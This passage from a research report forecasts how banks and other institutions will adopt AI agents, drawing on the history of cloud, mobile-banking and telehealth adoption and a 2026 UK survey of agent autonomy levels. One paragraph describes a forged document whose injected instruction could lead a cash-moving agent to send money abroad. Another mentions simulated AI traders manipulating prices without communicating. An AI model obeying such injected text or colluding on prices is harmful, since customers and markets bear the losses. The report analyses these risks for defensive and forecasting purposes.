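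The OpenClaw bans were about ten months old in December 2026, and only three of the 12 chatbot bans had ended by that age. The lack of full reversals therefore does not yet show that bans on agents will last longer than bans on chatbots.

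## What held holdouts back and what moved them

Companies banned OpenClaw because they feared for their security. Many bank customers and lawyers gave the same reason for avoiding mobile banking and the cloud. Yet use of both rose while the share of non-users citing security stayed about the same. Either the worry did little to stop people or something else outweighed it. This matters for a forecast because someone who thinks fear is the main obstacle will expect banks to wait until developers fix prompt injection.

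### Stated worry and actual behaviour

Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for people who say they care about privacy but share their data anyway. The legal scholar Daniel Solove doubts that the paradox exists, because surveys cover privacy in general while experiments observe one narrow choice. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Privacy and Digital Demand*, avoided this problem by asking 14,250 users of the Chinese payment app Alipay about sharing data with the small programs that outside companies run inside the app, for example to rent out bicycles, and then checking Alipay's records of that sharing. Before opening one of these programs, a user must agree to share some data, which may be a nickname or a national ID number.

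| Stated concern about sharing data with these programs (July 2020) | Share of users | Programs allowed in the 13 months before | Programs allowed in the 17 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not concerned | 15% | 11.2 | 22.5 |
| Concerned | 39% | 11.5 | 24.6 |
| Very concerned | 46% | 11.3 | 23.8 |

Alipay users who worried about privacy shared their data at least as freely as other users, even after Chen and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, city and digital experience. Their worry seems to have been real, since they were more likely to cancel permissions and tighten their privacy settings. Chen and colleagues think that people who use digital services heavily have more reason to worry but also want the services more. The study covered only people who already used Alipay, so it can't show how many people stayed off it because they were worried.

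*The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) describes a more controlled test. In 2014 a student club at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offered every undergraduate $100 in Bitcoin, and 3,108 signed up. The researchers asked these students for friends' email addresses and offered a random half of them a pizza to share with the friends they named. In that half, 5% gave only invalid addresses when asked without a reward, compared with 2.5% when offered the pizza. Students who had rated privacy as important responded to the pizza much as the others did. But about 95% had given at least one real address without any reward, so the pizza changed few students' behaviour.

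The experimenters also showed some students a paragraph about encryption software that was irrelevant to the privacy of their Bitcoin transactions, and those students then did less to protect themselves from surveillance. Reassurance can therefore increase risky use without reducing the risk, and some security certificates may partly work this way. Students who learned more about the privacy trade-offs were just as likely as others to go against their stated preferences, according to the later version of the paper, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (2026).

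Meta-analyses disagree about the privacy paradox. Secinti and colleagues combined 166 studies of 75,269 people and found that privacy concerns did not predict use of social networks, but that concerned people were less likely to use online services. *A meta-analysis to explore privacy cognition and information disclosure of internet users* (Yu et al., 2020) found that concern reduced what people intended to disclose but not what they actually disclosed, while perceived risk reduced both. Dienlin and Sun dispute that analysis in *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, citing flawed logic and implausible results.

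Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure worry. Masur (2023), cited by Peng and colleagues, found that the choice of measure accounted for about 55% of the variation in results. Questions about the specific behaviour predicted it better than questions about privacy in general. Asking banks whether they would let an agent pay invoices should therefore be more useful than asking whether they worry about AI.

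### How much perceived risk matters

*Factors affecting consumers' mobile payment behavior* (Liu, Ben and Zhang, 2019) pooled 61 papers on why people intend to pay by phone. The effects below are in standard deviations. For example, people whose trust is one standard deviation higher have an intention to use mobile payments about 0.43 standard deviations higher, if the other factors in the model are the same.

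| Factor | Average effect on intention to use mobile payments |
|---|---|
| Trust | 0.43 |
| Perceived security | 0.39 |
| Social influence | 0.31 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 |
| Ease of use | 0.21 |
| Perceived risk | −0.12 |

Perceived risk appears to have the weakest direct effect on intention, but it also reduces trust, with an effect of −0.24. Multiplying that by the effect of trust on intention gives about −0.10, which brings the total effect of risk to roughly −0.22. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different sets of studies, whose results varied widely. The wording also matters, since "perceived security" had a much larger effect than "perceived risk", though the two are close to opposites.

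Only four of the studies linked intention to actual use, with an average effect of 0.40, which would shrink the effect of risk on actual use to about −0.09. Security worries therefore probably do slow adoption, but by less than the reasons people give in surveys suggest.

Many worried people take precautions instead of avoiding a technology. In 2015, 76% of smartphone users told the Federal Reserve that they did not send or access sensitive data over public Wi-Fi. Others limit what they use it for, like the lawyers who kept confidential work out of the cloud.

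### Satisfaction with the existing method

People gain little from a new tool when the old one works well, so even a small risk can outweigh the benefit. Most people who didn't use mobile banking said their needs were already met.

Banks behaved similarly in deciding whether to offer online banking. Hernández-Murillo, Llobet and Fuentes (2006), in *Strategic Online-Banking Adoption*, followed US banks from 2003 to 2006, when the share whose websites let customers carry out transactions rose from about half to 80%. Banks with many branches for their size were slower to adopt, probably because they already had a way to reach customers. But an earlier study by DeYoung and colleagues, using late-1990s data, had found a positive association between branches and online banking.

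Mobile payments spread unevenly between countries for a similar reason, according to Liu and colleagues. People in developing countries who had mostly paid in cash took them up faster than Americans and Europeans, who already had cards. This is weaker evidence than the study of banks because the countries also differ in regulation and internet access. Lawyers are a partial exception, since only about a quarter of those who avoided the cloud said their existing software was good enough.

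### Liability and rules

Managers may refuse a tool that would benefit the institution as a whole because they could be fined, sued or dismissed if they approve it and it leaks data. They are rarely blamed for the savings the institution misses when they refuse.

Hospitals provide the best evidence that liability slows adoption. Electronic medical records leave a fuller and more accessible trail than paper, which could help patients who sue. *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) found that hospitals were a third less likely to adopt electronic records in states with rules that made such records easier to use in court. But those states may differ in other ways, and lawyers, who risk professional discipline, were apparently no slower than other professionals to adopt the cloud.

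There is little evidence in the cloud records that unclear rules delayed adoption. Banks and hospitals used cloud services before their regulators published guidance, and lawyers' use stalled after most of the ethics opinions had come out. Guidance may have mattered more for sensitive systems, but there are no yearly figures to test that.

New rules can even slow adoption. An earlier study by Miller and Tucker found that state laws restricting how hospitals could disclose patient information reduced adoption of electronic records by 11% per three-year period, or 24% overall, according to Health Imaging's report on the *Management Science* paper. The value of electronic records depends partly on sharing them. In states without such laws, one hospital's adoption made a neighbouring hospital 7% more likely to adopt, but this effect disappeared in states with the laws, the University of Virginia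 reported. Hospital administrators said the rules made exchanging records harder and more expensive.

### Old systems and the value of waiting

Moving an old payment system to the cloud takes programmers who understand both the old system and the new one, but renting email does not. Old systems therefore better explain why some institutions use the cloud only a little than why others don't use it at all. Size had the largest effect on when banks adopted online banking, according to Hernández-Murillo and colleagues. Larger banks adopted it earlier, partly because the set-up cost rises little with size.

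When a move is expensive to reverse, an institution may also do better to wait for more information, even if moving now would be profitable on average. Suppose moving a system would cost a bank $100 million that it could not recover. The move would be worth either $160 million or $60 million, with equal chances, and the bank will find out which in a year by watching others. Moving now is worth 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 60 − 100 = $10 million on average.

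If the bank waits, it can move only if the news is good, which gives it a 50% chance of gaining $60 million. With a 10% discount for the delay, waiting is worth 0.5 × 60 / 1.1 ≈ $27 million, so the bank should wait.

The answer would change if the bank could try the system now and leave after a year having lost only $3 million. Trying it would then be worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 3 = $28.5 million, slightly more than waiting. Competition could also make waiting less attractive. If waiting let rivals take customers worth $40 million in the good case, it would be worth only 0.5 × (60 − 40) / 1.1 ≈ $9 million, and the bank should adopt the system now.

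Nickerson and Sullivan's *Financial Innovation, Strategic Real Options and Endogenous Competition* applied this reasoning to internet banking. Their model predicted that leading banks would move earlier when demand was more certain or their rivals were small, and data from 1999 fitted the prediction, according to Hernández-Murillo and colleagues. Waiting also saved money, because building an online banking system in-house cost more than $500,000 in 2000 and prices then fell. One year of data can't show whether a bank was waiting for information or wasn't interested. Still, banks moved email and risk calculations to the cloud before payments, which fits this reasoning.

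### Pressure from rivals, staff and suppliers

Hernández-Murillo and colleagues also found that banks were more likely to adopt online banking when their rivals already had. For each bank, they calculated the share of its local markets held by rivals that offered online banking, giving more weight to places where the bank held more of its deposits. The result held when they defined the markets differently and when they tested whether local conditions had led all the banks to adopt at once. Banks may have feared losing customers, though the study did not observe customers leaving.

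Staff put pressure on their employers by using tools without approval, which leaves managers choosing between uncontrolled use and a version they can control. All but one of the chatbot bans that have ended were followed by an in-house tool or a business version. This suggests that private versions help end bans, though these institutions might have relented anyway.

Suppliers can push holdouts to switch by withdrawing the older product. Atlassian, which makes software for tracking teams' work, stopped selling new licences for its Server products in 2021 and ended support for them in February 2024. Customers who refused to move to its cloud could buy a more expensive edition to run themselves, but in 2025 Atlassian announced that it would end that edition in 2029. An unsupported product gets riskier each year because nobody fixes newly discovered security flaws.

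Some holdouts pay for more time. When Microsoft ended support for Windows XP in 2014, the UK government paid the company about £5.5 million for another year of security fixes for XP and other old programs. Ending support clearly gets some customers to upgrade, but suppliers seldom publish how many upgrade, pay to delay or switch to a competitor.

### The pandemic

In 2020 the pandemic suddenly made many existing methods unavailable or dangerous. The largest change was in telehealth (medical appointments by video or phone). Telehealth visits paid for by Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020, according to the US health department.

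Fear of infection was only part of the reason for the shift to remote visits. Medicare had previously paid for few of them, mostly for rural patients, but in March 2020 it began covering them much more widely. The same month, the health department said it would not penalise doctors who in good faith used everyday video apps that fell short of its privacy rules. Patients' needs, doctors' pay and legal liability all changed within weeks, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

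Much of the pandemic shift to telehealth did not last. According to the health policy organisation KFF, nearly half of Medicare patients had a telehealth visit in the second quarter of 2020, compared with about one in eight in the last quarter of 2023. Use was still far above its 2019 level, but many patients went back to the doctor's office once they could.

Video meetings spread even while strangers were breaking into them and their security was attracting bad publicity. Zoom said that its daily meeting participants, counting a person once for each meeting joined, rose from about 10 million in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020. In early April, New York City's schools told teachers to stop using Zoom. They allowed it again about a month later, after the company had tightened its security. Three years later the schools banned ChatGPT, which teachers could easily do without at the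 time, and that ban lasted four months.

The pandemic had less effect on banking, because most customers still had other ways to reach their money. The share of US households using mobile banking as their main method rose half as much between 2019 and 2021 as in the previous two years. The rise was larger than before only among the oldest households, at 7.0 percentage points compared with 5.8. Lawyers' reported use of the cloud barely changed.

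### After breaches and disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data from American internet companies under a programme called PRISM. Analysts expected foreign customers to leave US cloud suppliers.

*The Economic Cost of PRISM on the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry* (2013), by the Washington think tank ITIF, estimated that US cloud providers would lose $22 billion to $35 billion by 2016. It assumed that they would lose 10 to 20% of the foreign market, partly because 10% of foreign respondents to one survey had cancelled a project with a US provider. *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, by the research firm Forrester, suggested that the loss could reach $180 billion, a quarter of the industry's revenue. The legal news service Out-Law wrote that a Swiss hosting company had reported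 a 45% rise in revenue in the month after the PRISM disclosures.

In *PRISM's Business Impact*, Forrester later cut its estimate to $47 billion over three years. That is about a quarter of its earlier maximum but above ITIF's range, probably in part because it includes outsourcing as well as the cloud. Fewer than a third of the non-US companies Forrester surveyed had moved data away from US suppliers, while more than 90% said the leak had led to more use of encryption. ITIF, however, told Fortune (2015) that losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion, though it gave no new figure. All these numbers are estimates, because nobody can directly observe sales that never happened.

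Cloud use kept growing after the disclosures, though they may have cost US suppliers billions of dollars. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from about $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016, although those figures include American customers. The share of EU businesses paying for cloud services nearly tripled between 2014 and 2025. European suppliers did not gain much from the distrust, since their share of the European cloud market roughly halved between 2017 and 2022, according to Synergy Research Group.

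The breach at Capital One, a large US bank that had moved much of its computing to Amazon, tested a cautious industry more directly. In July 2019 the bank announced that an intruder had exploited a firewall the bank had set up incorrectly and obtained data on about 106 million people. A US bank regulator fined Capital One $80 million in 2020, partly for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud.

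Capital One nevertheless finished closing its own data centres that year, and by 2021 more than 90% of US banks used some cloud service. Without a matching survey from before the breach, we cannot tell whether other banks slowed down. Other banks could also check for the cause of the breach and fix it. A large theft through prompt injection might deter banks for longer, because they would not have a complete fix.

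### Ranking the causes

The ranking below reflects strength of evidence, not size of effect. It gives more weight to observed behaviour than to stated reasons, and more to comparisons between similar institutions than to evidence that one event followed another.

| Rank | Cause | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How good the existing method is, including its sudden loss | Consistent evidence from customers, banks and patients, although payment and legal rules changed alongside telehealth |
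| 2 | Pressure from rivals | Researchers tracked banks over time and tested other explanations, but only for online banking |
| 3 | Liability and restrictive rules | Comparisons between states, all involving hospitals' electronic records |
| 4 | Security worries | Many studies, with a small average effect and disputed methods |
| 5 | Private or dedicated versions | Ended most of the known chatbot bans, with no comparison group |
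| 6 | Old systems and lack of skills | Fits the slow move of core systems, but relies largely on what institutions report |
| 7 | The value of waiting | Sound theory, with little direct evidence |
| 8 | Suppliers withdrawing the old option | Clear mechanism, but few figures on what customers did |
| 9 | Official guidance and certification | Much adoption came first, and the effect on sensitive uses is unmeasured |
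| 10 | Breaches and disclosures | Adoption continued after both cases, and neither shows how fast it would otherwise have grown |

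## Turning the records into yearly rates and testing them

To predict how many holdouts will adopt a technology in a year, a forecaster who knows what moves them still needs a yearly rate that carries over from one technology to another. The two common ways to calculate this rate make different assumptions about the holdouts and can give very different forecasts from the same surveys.

### The yearly conversion rate

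If N₁ is the share of non-users in one survey and N₂ the share t years later, then:

yearly conversion rate = 1 − (N₂ / N₁)^(1/t)

EUbusiness reported that the share of EU enterprises paying for cloud services rose from 17.8% in 2014 to 52.7% in 2025. The share of non-users therefore fell from 82.2% to 47.3% in 11 years. The ratio is 47.3/82.2 ≈ 0.575, and its eleventh root is about 0.951, so the share of non-users fell by an average of about 4.9% a year.

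Projecting this rate forward assumes that non-users are equally likely to convert every year, however many others already have. The formula also assumes that every non-user would eventually convert, which is doubtful for the cloud. Finland, the leading country, was at 79% in 2025, up from 78% in 2023 according to Stackscale's *Cloud adoption among EU enterprises in 2023*, a cloud supplier's summary of Eurostat data, so it may be levelling off.

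If adoption has a ceiling below 100%, the forecaster counts only the non-users who would eventually convert. If the EU's ceiling is 80%, the share of enterprises still to convert fell from 80 − 17.8 = 62.2% to 80 − 52.7 = 27.3% over 11 years, so the yearly rate is 1 − (27.3/62.2)^(1/11) ≈ 7.2%. Counting all non-users gives a rate of about 5%.

### The logistic slope

The second measure uses the odds of being a user, which are the share of users divided by the share of non-users. If p is the share of users, the odds are p/(1 − p). A group with 20% users has odds of 0.25, or one user for every four non-users. The logistic slope is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the odds:

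logistic slope = [ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁/(1 − p₁))] / t

For EU enterprises, the logarithm of the odds of using the cloud rose by 1.64 in 11 years, from −1.53 to 0.11, which is a slope of about 0.15 a year. The odds therefore grew by about 16% a year (e^0.15 ≈ 1.16). Griliches measured the spread of hybrid corn in the same units, except that he calculated each district's slope against its own ceiling. Going from 12% to 88% takes four years at a slope of 1.00 and about 27 years at 0.15.

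This formula assumes that the odds grow by the same proportion every year, which produces the S-shaped logistic curve. The yearly conversion rate among non-users is then roughly the slope times the share of users, so it rises as use spreads. With a slope of 0.24, about 5% of non-users convert in a year when a fifth of the group are users, and about 12% when half are. That fits cases where holdouts respond to their rivals or learn from people who already use the tool. The formula also assumes a ceiling of 100%. For a lower ceiling K, the forecaster replaces 1 − p with K − p.

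### Rates for the cloud and mobile banking

The table applies both formulas to the surveys of lawyers, EU enterprises and bank customers.

| Group and use | Years | Users, first and last year | Yearly conversion rate | Logistic slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US lawyers, any cloud use | 2012–2019 | 21% to 58% | 9% | 0.24 |
| EU enterprises, paid cloud | 2014–2025 | 17.8% to 52.7% | 5% | 0.15 |
| US households, any mobile banking | 2013–2023 | 23.2% to 74.9% | 11% | 0.23 |
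| US households, mobile banking as main method | 2013–2023 | 5.5% to 48.3% | 6% | 0.28 |
| US phone owners with a bank account, mobile banking | 2011–2014 | 22% to 39% | 8% | 0.27 |
| US phone owners, mobile payments | 2011–2014 | 12% to 22% | 4% | 0.24 |

The last two rows stop at 2014 because the Federal Reserve changed its question about mobile payments in 2015. Over those three years, non-users took up mobile payments at about half the rate they took up mobile banking. This matters for AI agents because making payments is one of the riskier things they can do.

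Sampling error of up to 4 percentage points in the 2019 figure would put the lawyers' rate anywhere from 7% to 10% a year. The choice of years changes the rate more. It was under 4% from 2013 to 2016 and about 12% from 2016 to 2019, but 9% again over the whole period from 2012 to 2024.

Averages also hide large differences within a group. Between 2018 and 2025, about 15% of Italy's non-users became users each year, compared with about 2% in Greece and Bulgaria. The figures for all three countries come from the same survey and cover the same technology.

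The two measures can rank groups in opposite orders. The FDIC found that the share of householders using mobile banking as their main method rose between 2013 and 2023 from 12.8% to 74.8% among those aged 25 to 34, and from 0.6% to 19.3% among those aged 65 or older. The younger group's conversion rate was about 12% a year and the older group's about 2%. But the older group had the steeper slope, 0.37 against 0.30, because its odds started near zero. The share of banks that let customers' agents make payments also starts near zero, so its slope can be steep even if very few banks convert.

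### How the rates changed over time

If either assumption held exactly, one of the two measures would stay constant. Neither did for mobile banking.

| Period | Conversion rate, any use | Conversion rate, main method | Logistic slope, main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | 6% | 2% | 0.28 |
| 2015–2017 | 6% | 3% | 0.28 |
| 2017–2019 | 22% | 12% | 0.53 |
| 2019–2021 | 12% | 7% | 0.20 |
| 2021–2023 | 6% | 4% | 0.10 |

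The slope for the main method was steady at 0.28 until 2017, consistent with a logistic curve. It then nearly doubled, and by 2021–2023 it had fallen to about a third of its original value. The conversion rate for any use rose to 22% and then fell back to 6%.

The late decline probably happened because the keenest people converted first. In 2013, the non-users included people who were only waiting for a better phone, but by 2023 few of them were left. The rate would also fall if some people were never going to convert. Either way, the late rates describe the people who are hardest to persuade. The institutions without AI agents in 2026 still include both eager and reluctant ones, so the earlier rates are the better comparison for them.

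### The Bass model and early ceilings

The marketing scholar Frank Bass combined the two assumptions in a 1969 model that researchers still use to forecast sales of new products. In the Bass model, the share of remaining potential adopters who adopt in a year is:

a + b × (share of potential adopters who already have)

The innovation coefficient, a, represents adoption that happens regardless of what others do, and the imitation coefficient, b, represents adoption that follows earlier adopters. The conversion rate is constant if b is zero, and the model becomes a logistic curve with a slope of b if a is zero. "Potential adopters" are the people who have not yet adopted, counted up to the ceiling, which researchers usually estimate from the same data as the two coefficients.

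*Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a chapter of an online marketing textbook, gives average values of b from 0.38 to 0.53, with higher values for industrial and medical innovations than for household goods. Typical values of a are much smaller, around 0.03. With a = 0.03 and b = 0.38, 3% of potential adopters adopt in the first year, and once half have adopted, about 22% of the remainder adopt each year.

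EU enterprises were far slower. About half of them used the cloud between 2023 and 2025, and each year about 7% of those that didn't use it started to, or 11% of the remaining potential users if at most 80% of enterprises will ever adopt it. The typical values probably exaggerate how fast products spread, partly because researchers have more data on successful products than on failures. The same chapter warns that models of this kind tend to estimate b too high and the ceiling too low. It gives an average ceiling of 52% in developed countries, so assuming 100% would be wrong for most products.

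The ceiling is hard to estimate while adoption is under way. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, examined published estimates in which the ceiling was often close to the number of adopters in the last period of data. The estimate of b tended to fall as researchers added later years, and to be lower when the estimated ceiling was higher. So researchers who fit a curve early tend to conclude that adoption was fast and is nearly complete. As more people adopt, later estimates show a higher ceiling and a slower pace.

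In the survey of lawyers, use of the cloud stayed at about 31% from 2013 to 2015, LawNext reported. A ceiling estimated from those figures would probably have been about a third, but use reached 75% by 2024. Forecasters could now make the same mistake with the American Bankers Association's polls, in which mobile apps levelled off at 55% and 54%.

*The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* reports that the bias can also go the opposite way, depending on whether the adoption curve is skewed towards early or late adopters. Since nobody knows the skew in advance, a forecaster can't correct the bias by raising every early ceiling estimate by a fixed amount. It is safer to compare a forecast that assumes a ceiling of 100% with one that assumes a plausible lower ceiling.

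For mobile banking as the main method, the choice of ceiling makes little difference to the early projections. A logistic curve through the 2013 and 2017 figures projects 24% for 2019 with a ceiling of 100% and 23% with a ceiling of 60%. By 2027 the gap is much wider, with projections of 74% and 52%.

### Testing the curves on past data

A forecaster can test these methods by calculating a rate from two early surveys, projecting it forward and comparing the result with later surveys.

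Forecasts for EU enterprises need to keep figures with and without the UK separate. In Eurostat's 2018 release, which includes the UK, cloud use rose from 19% in 2014 to 26% in 2018. Without the UK, it rose from 17.8% to 24%. Logistic curves through these figures predict 42% for 2025 with the UK and 38% without it. Actual use in 2025, without the UK, was 52.7%. Joining the 17.8% to the 26% by mistake would give a prediction of 45%, which is closer only because the error from mixing the surveys happens to offset some of the error in the method.

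The 38% also depends heavily on which two years the curve passes through. ECO News' *35% of Portuguese companies use cloud services* (2021) gives 19% for 2016 and 36% for 2020, both excluding the UK.

| Years used for the logistic curve | Forecast for 2025 |
|---|---|
| 2014 and 2016 | 25% |
| 2014 and 2018 | 38% |
| 2014 and 2020 | 55% |
| 2018 and 2020 | 70% |
| Outcome | 52.7% |

The two curves based on surveys only two years apart did worst, because small errors have a large effect over short gaps. Even over four years, rounding the 2018 figure to 24% could move the forecast by about 2 points either way.

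Changes in the survey may have contributed to the jump between 2018 and 2020. Eurostat (2025) warns that it has to adapt its questions as technology changes, which limits comparisons over time, and Stackscale notes breaks in the series. The pandemic can explain little of the jump, because firms usually answer in the first half of the year, so most 2020 answers would have come before or soon after it began. Sampling error is not a serious problem in a survey of more than 150,000 firms.

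The next table repeats the test with other series. For the FDIC's figures on any use of mobile banking, the test uses numbers a forecaster would have had at the time, since RegReport's *Rates of ‘unbanked, underbanked’ households fell in 2017, report states* (2018) gave the same figures for 2013 and 2015 as the FDIC's latest report. The lawyers' curve uses 31% for 2013 and 38% for 2016.

| Series | Years used | Forecast year | Constant conversion rate | Logistic curve | Outcome |
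|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU enterprises, paid cloud | 2014, 2018 | 2025 | 34% | 38% | 53% |
| Lawyers, any cloud use | 2013, 2016 | 2019 | 44% | 46% | 58% |
| Lawyers, any cloud use | 2013, 2016 | 2024 | 53% | 58% | 75% |
| Mobile banking, phone owners | 2011, 2013 | 2015 | 42% | 46% | 43% |
| Mobile banking, households | 2013, 2015 | 2017 | 40% | 42% | 40% |
| Mobile banking, households | 2013, 2015 | 2019 | 46% | 53% | 64% |
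| Mobile banking, households | 2013, 2015 | 2021 | 53% | 64% | 72% |
| Mobile banking, households | 2013, 2015 | 2023 | 58% | 73% | 75% |
| Mobile banking, main method | 2013, 2017 | 2019 | 20% | 24% | 34% |
| Mobile banking, main method | 2013, 2017 | 2021 | 24% | 35% | 44% |
| Mobile banking, main method | 2013, 2017 | 2023 | 28% | 49% | 48% |

The logistic curve was off by about 8 points on average, and the constant conversion rate by about 15. The constant rate was too low all 11 times because it was based on early years and didn't account for adoption speeding up. The logistic curve was too low eight times.

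The curve's best result, for mobile banking as the main method in 2023, was partly luck. The curve was 10 points too low in 2019 and 8 points too low in 2021. It caught up only because actual growth slowed to about 5 points between 2021 and 2023, while the curve rose by about 14. The curve would reach 62% in 2025, and the recent figures give no reason to expect such a rise.

Errors in the share of users can also mean errors of years in timing. The curve for EU enterprises would reach 52.7% in 2031, six years late. The lawyers' curve would reach 58% more than four years late, and the curve for mobile banking as the main method would reach 34% about two years late. A forecast of when half of banks will do something should therefore give a much wider range than seems natural.

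All the large misses came from jumps with no sign in the earlier figures: lawyers in 2017, mobile banking between 2017 and 2019, and EU enterprises between 2018 and 2020. Changes in the surveys may explain part of each jump, but that would be little help to a forecaster, because forecasts are checked against the same surveys.

### Testing what people said they would do

Forecasters can also ask holdouts about their plans. The Federal Reserve did this in its first survey, of 2,002 mobile phone owners. Of these, 418 already used mobile banking, 182 said they would probably or definitely start within 12 months, and 246 more said they would probably or definitely start at some point. These three groups total 846 people, or 42%, which the Federal Reserve described as the implied peak of adoption, though it added that the spread of smartphones should push use up further.

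The one-year part of this forecast was close. Current users and those planning to start within 12 months made up 30% of phone owners, and a year later 29% of phone owners with a bank account used mobile banking. The two groups differ slightly because the second leaves out people without an account.

That accuracy probably came from errors that cancelled out. In the Federal Reserve's later panel, most people who expected to start did not, and some who expected not to start did. These groups may have roughly balanced in 2012, but there is no reason to expect that every time.

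The implied peak of 42% was too low. By 2015, 43% of phone owners with an account used mobile banking, and in 2017 the share was 51% of adults with an account, according to a different online survey reported by Merry. By 2023 it was about 75% of households with an account. Some of the growth came from adults who had been too young for the 2011 survey, but a gap this large means that many people who had no plans to ever start did so anyway.

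Lawyers' reported use of the cloud also grew faster than their plans implied. In 2016, according to LawNext, 38% of lawyers used the cloud, 53% did not and 10% did not know. Of those who did not, 7% planned to start within a year, 3% within two years and 17% at some point. If all of them had followed through, use would eventually have reached 38 + 0.27 × 53 ≈ 52%. Reported use reached that level the next year, though some of the increase probably came from lawyers who realised they were already using the cloud.

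Another 42% of the lawyers who didn't use the cloud in 2016 said they never would. They made up about 22% of all lawyers (0.42 × 53%). The later growth doesn't prove that any of them changed their minds, because 25% of lawyers still did not report using the cloud in 2024, enough to include all of them. But that would require nearly all the other lawyers, including those who had been undecided or didn't know, to have become users. Some of those who said "never" therefore probably did start using the cloud, or retired and were replaced by younger lawyers, but the surveys can't show how many.

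These results and the panel of bank customers suggest that people who plan to start within a year often don't, but that over several years many people start without having planned to. Even if only 2% of the people who firmly refuse started each year, as in the Federal Reserve's panel, about 18% would start within ten years, and the rate would probably rise as their friends and banks moved to phones. A bank's statement that it will not allow customers' AI agents is therefore good evidence of its policy over the next year but weak evidence of its policy in 2035.

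### How much error to allow

A range of 15 percentage points either side of the logistic forecast would have contained the outcome in ten of the 11 tests. But a fixed range doesn't work when the forecast is close to zero, as it will be for the riskiest uses of AI agents, because a forecast of 5% can't be 15 points too high.

Working in odds avoids this problem. In 10 of the 11 tests, the actual odds were between half and double the forecast odds, and in the other (lawyers in 2024) they were 2.1 times the forecast. To get a range, the forecaster converts the forecast share to odds, halves and doubles them, and converts both results back to shares. A forecast of 20% has odds of 0.25, so the range runs from odds of 0.125 to 0.5, or 11% to 33%. The range is 33% to 67% for a forecast of 50%, and about 3% to 10% for a forecast of 5%.

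The range contained the outcome in 10 of 11 tests, but the tests are not independent. Seven used the FDIC's surveys of the same population, and the same jump between 2017 and 2019 caused several of the forecast errors. It is safer to treat the range as about 80% likely to contain the outcome, rather than 90%. The range should not be much narrower for short forecasts, because the curve for mobile banking as the main method was already off by 10 percentage points after two years.

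The logistic curve was also about 7 points too low on average, but it was tested on the cloud and mobile banking, which both succeeded. A fair test would include technologies that stalled or lost users, such as telehealth. A curve drawn through telehealth's rise in 2020 would have predicted almost universal use, but many patients went back to in-person visits. Forecasters can't know in advance which kind of technology AI agents will be, so the curve's own figure is a better centre for the range than one raised by 7 points.

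Forecasts about a short list of institutions need wider ranges to allow for chance. If each of 20 banks has a 20% probability of converting, the expected number is four, and chance alone would typically move the count by about two either way. Banks also copy their rivals, so they are likely to convert in clusters, which makes very low and very high counts more common than if each bank decided independently.

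## AI agents in finance in 2026

Many large banks use AI agents for their own work but refuse to let customers' agents move money, so each kind of use needs its own adoption figure.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published jointly with the FCA on 26 October, is the survey with the clearest definitions of agent use inside firms. It received responses from 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of these, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents. About 80% of the 105 had deployed agents, and another 14% planned to within 12 months.

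### Four levels of autonomy

The survey sorted agents by how much they could do without a person. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Level | What the agent may do | Example | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Gather information and make suggestions, while a person decides | Reads a loan application, notes missing documents and drafts a recommendation for the loan officer | 80% |
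| Constrained execution | Act within rules that the firm sets in advance | Closes a fraud alert if the payment is under £50 and went to a shop the customer has used before | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy | Act by itself, but get a person's approval for certain actions | Corrects mismatched entries in the firm's accounts, and asks before changing anything over £10,000 | 22% |
| Broad autonomy | Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | Moves cash between the bank's own accounts during the day, and staff review the transfers the next morning | 2% |

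The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can have agents at several levels. The share of firms with decision-support agents is the same as the share with any agents, so nearly every firm that uses agents has some that only advise.

The level affects how much damage a prompt injection can do. If a forged document contains an instruction to send money abroad, the loan agent may write a bad recommendation, which the loan officer can reject. The fraud agent may wrongly close some alerts, but it cannot send money. The cash agent could make the transfer, and staff might not notice until the next morning.

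These percentages correspond to about 84 of the 105 firms with decision support, 48 with constrained execution, 23 with conditional autonomy and two with broad autonomy. Even if the 105 were a random sample of UK financial firms, the true share with broad autonomy could be from about 0.2% to 7%, so a later survey that found 5% would be weak evidence of growth.

### Which work firms give to agents

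The most common agents helped staff with office work and writing code. Only 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers, though 34% expected to within a year. For the most sensitive work, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving decisions on customers' loans or insurance claims, no more than nine of the 105 firms (9%) used agents or planned to within a year.

Large firms outside the survey are also cautious about AI trading. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a Financial Times report. The summary also describes a Wharton School study that simulated AI programs trading with each other. The programs could manipulate prices without communicating, just by repeatedly reacting to each other's trades. A person who approves each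 trade can catch a single bad order but may not notice this pattern.

Firms adopted AI while worrying about its security, as lawyers did with the cloud. According to DIGIT, 57% of respondents rated the current risk of criminals exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% gave the same rating to the risk over the next one to three years.

Their precautions were also patchy. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had company-wide AI policies or principles, but only about half reported continuous monitoring, tests for data leaks or regular reviews of their systems. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly important, up from 35% two years earlier. Yet only 24% of firms said they understood suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about security, 凤凰网 reported.

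### How representative the 105 firms are

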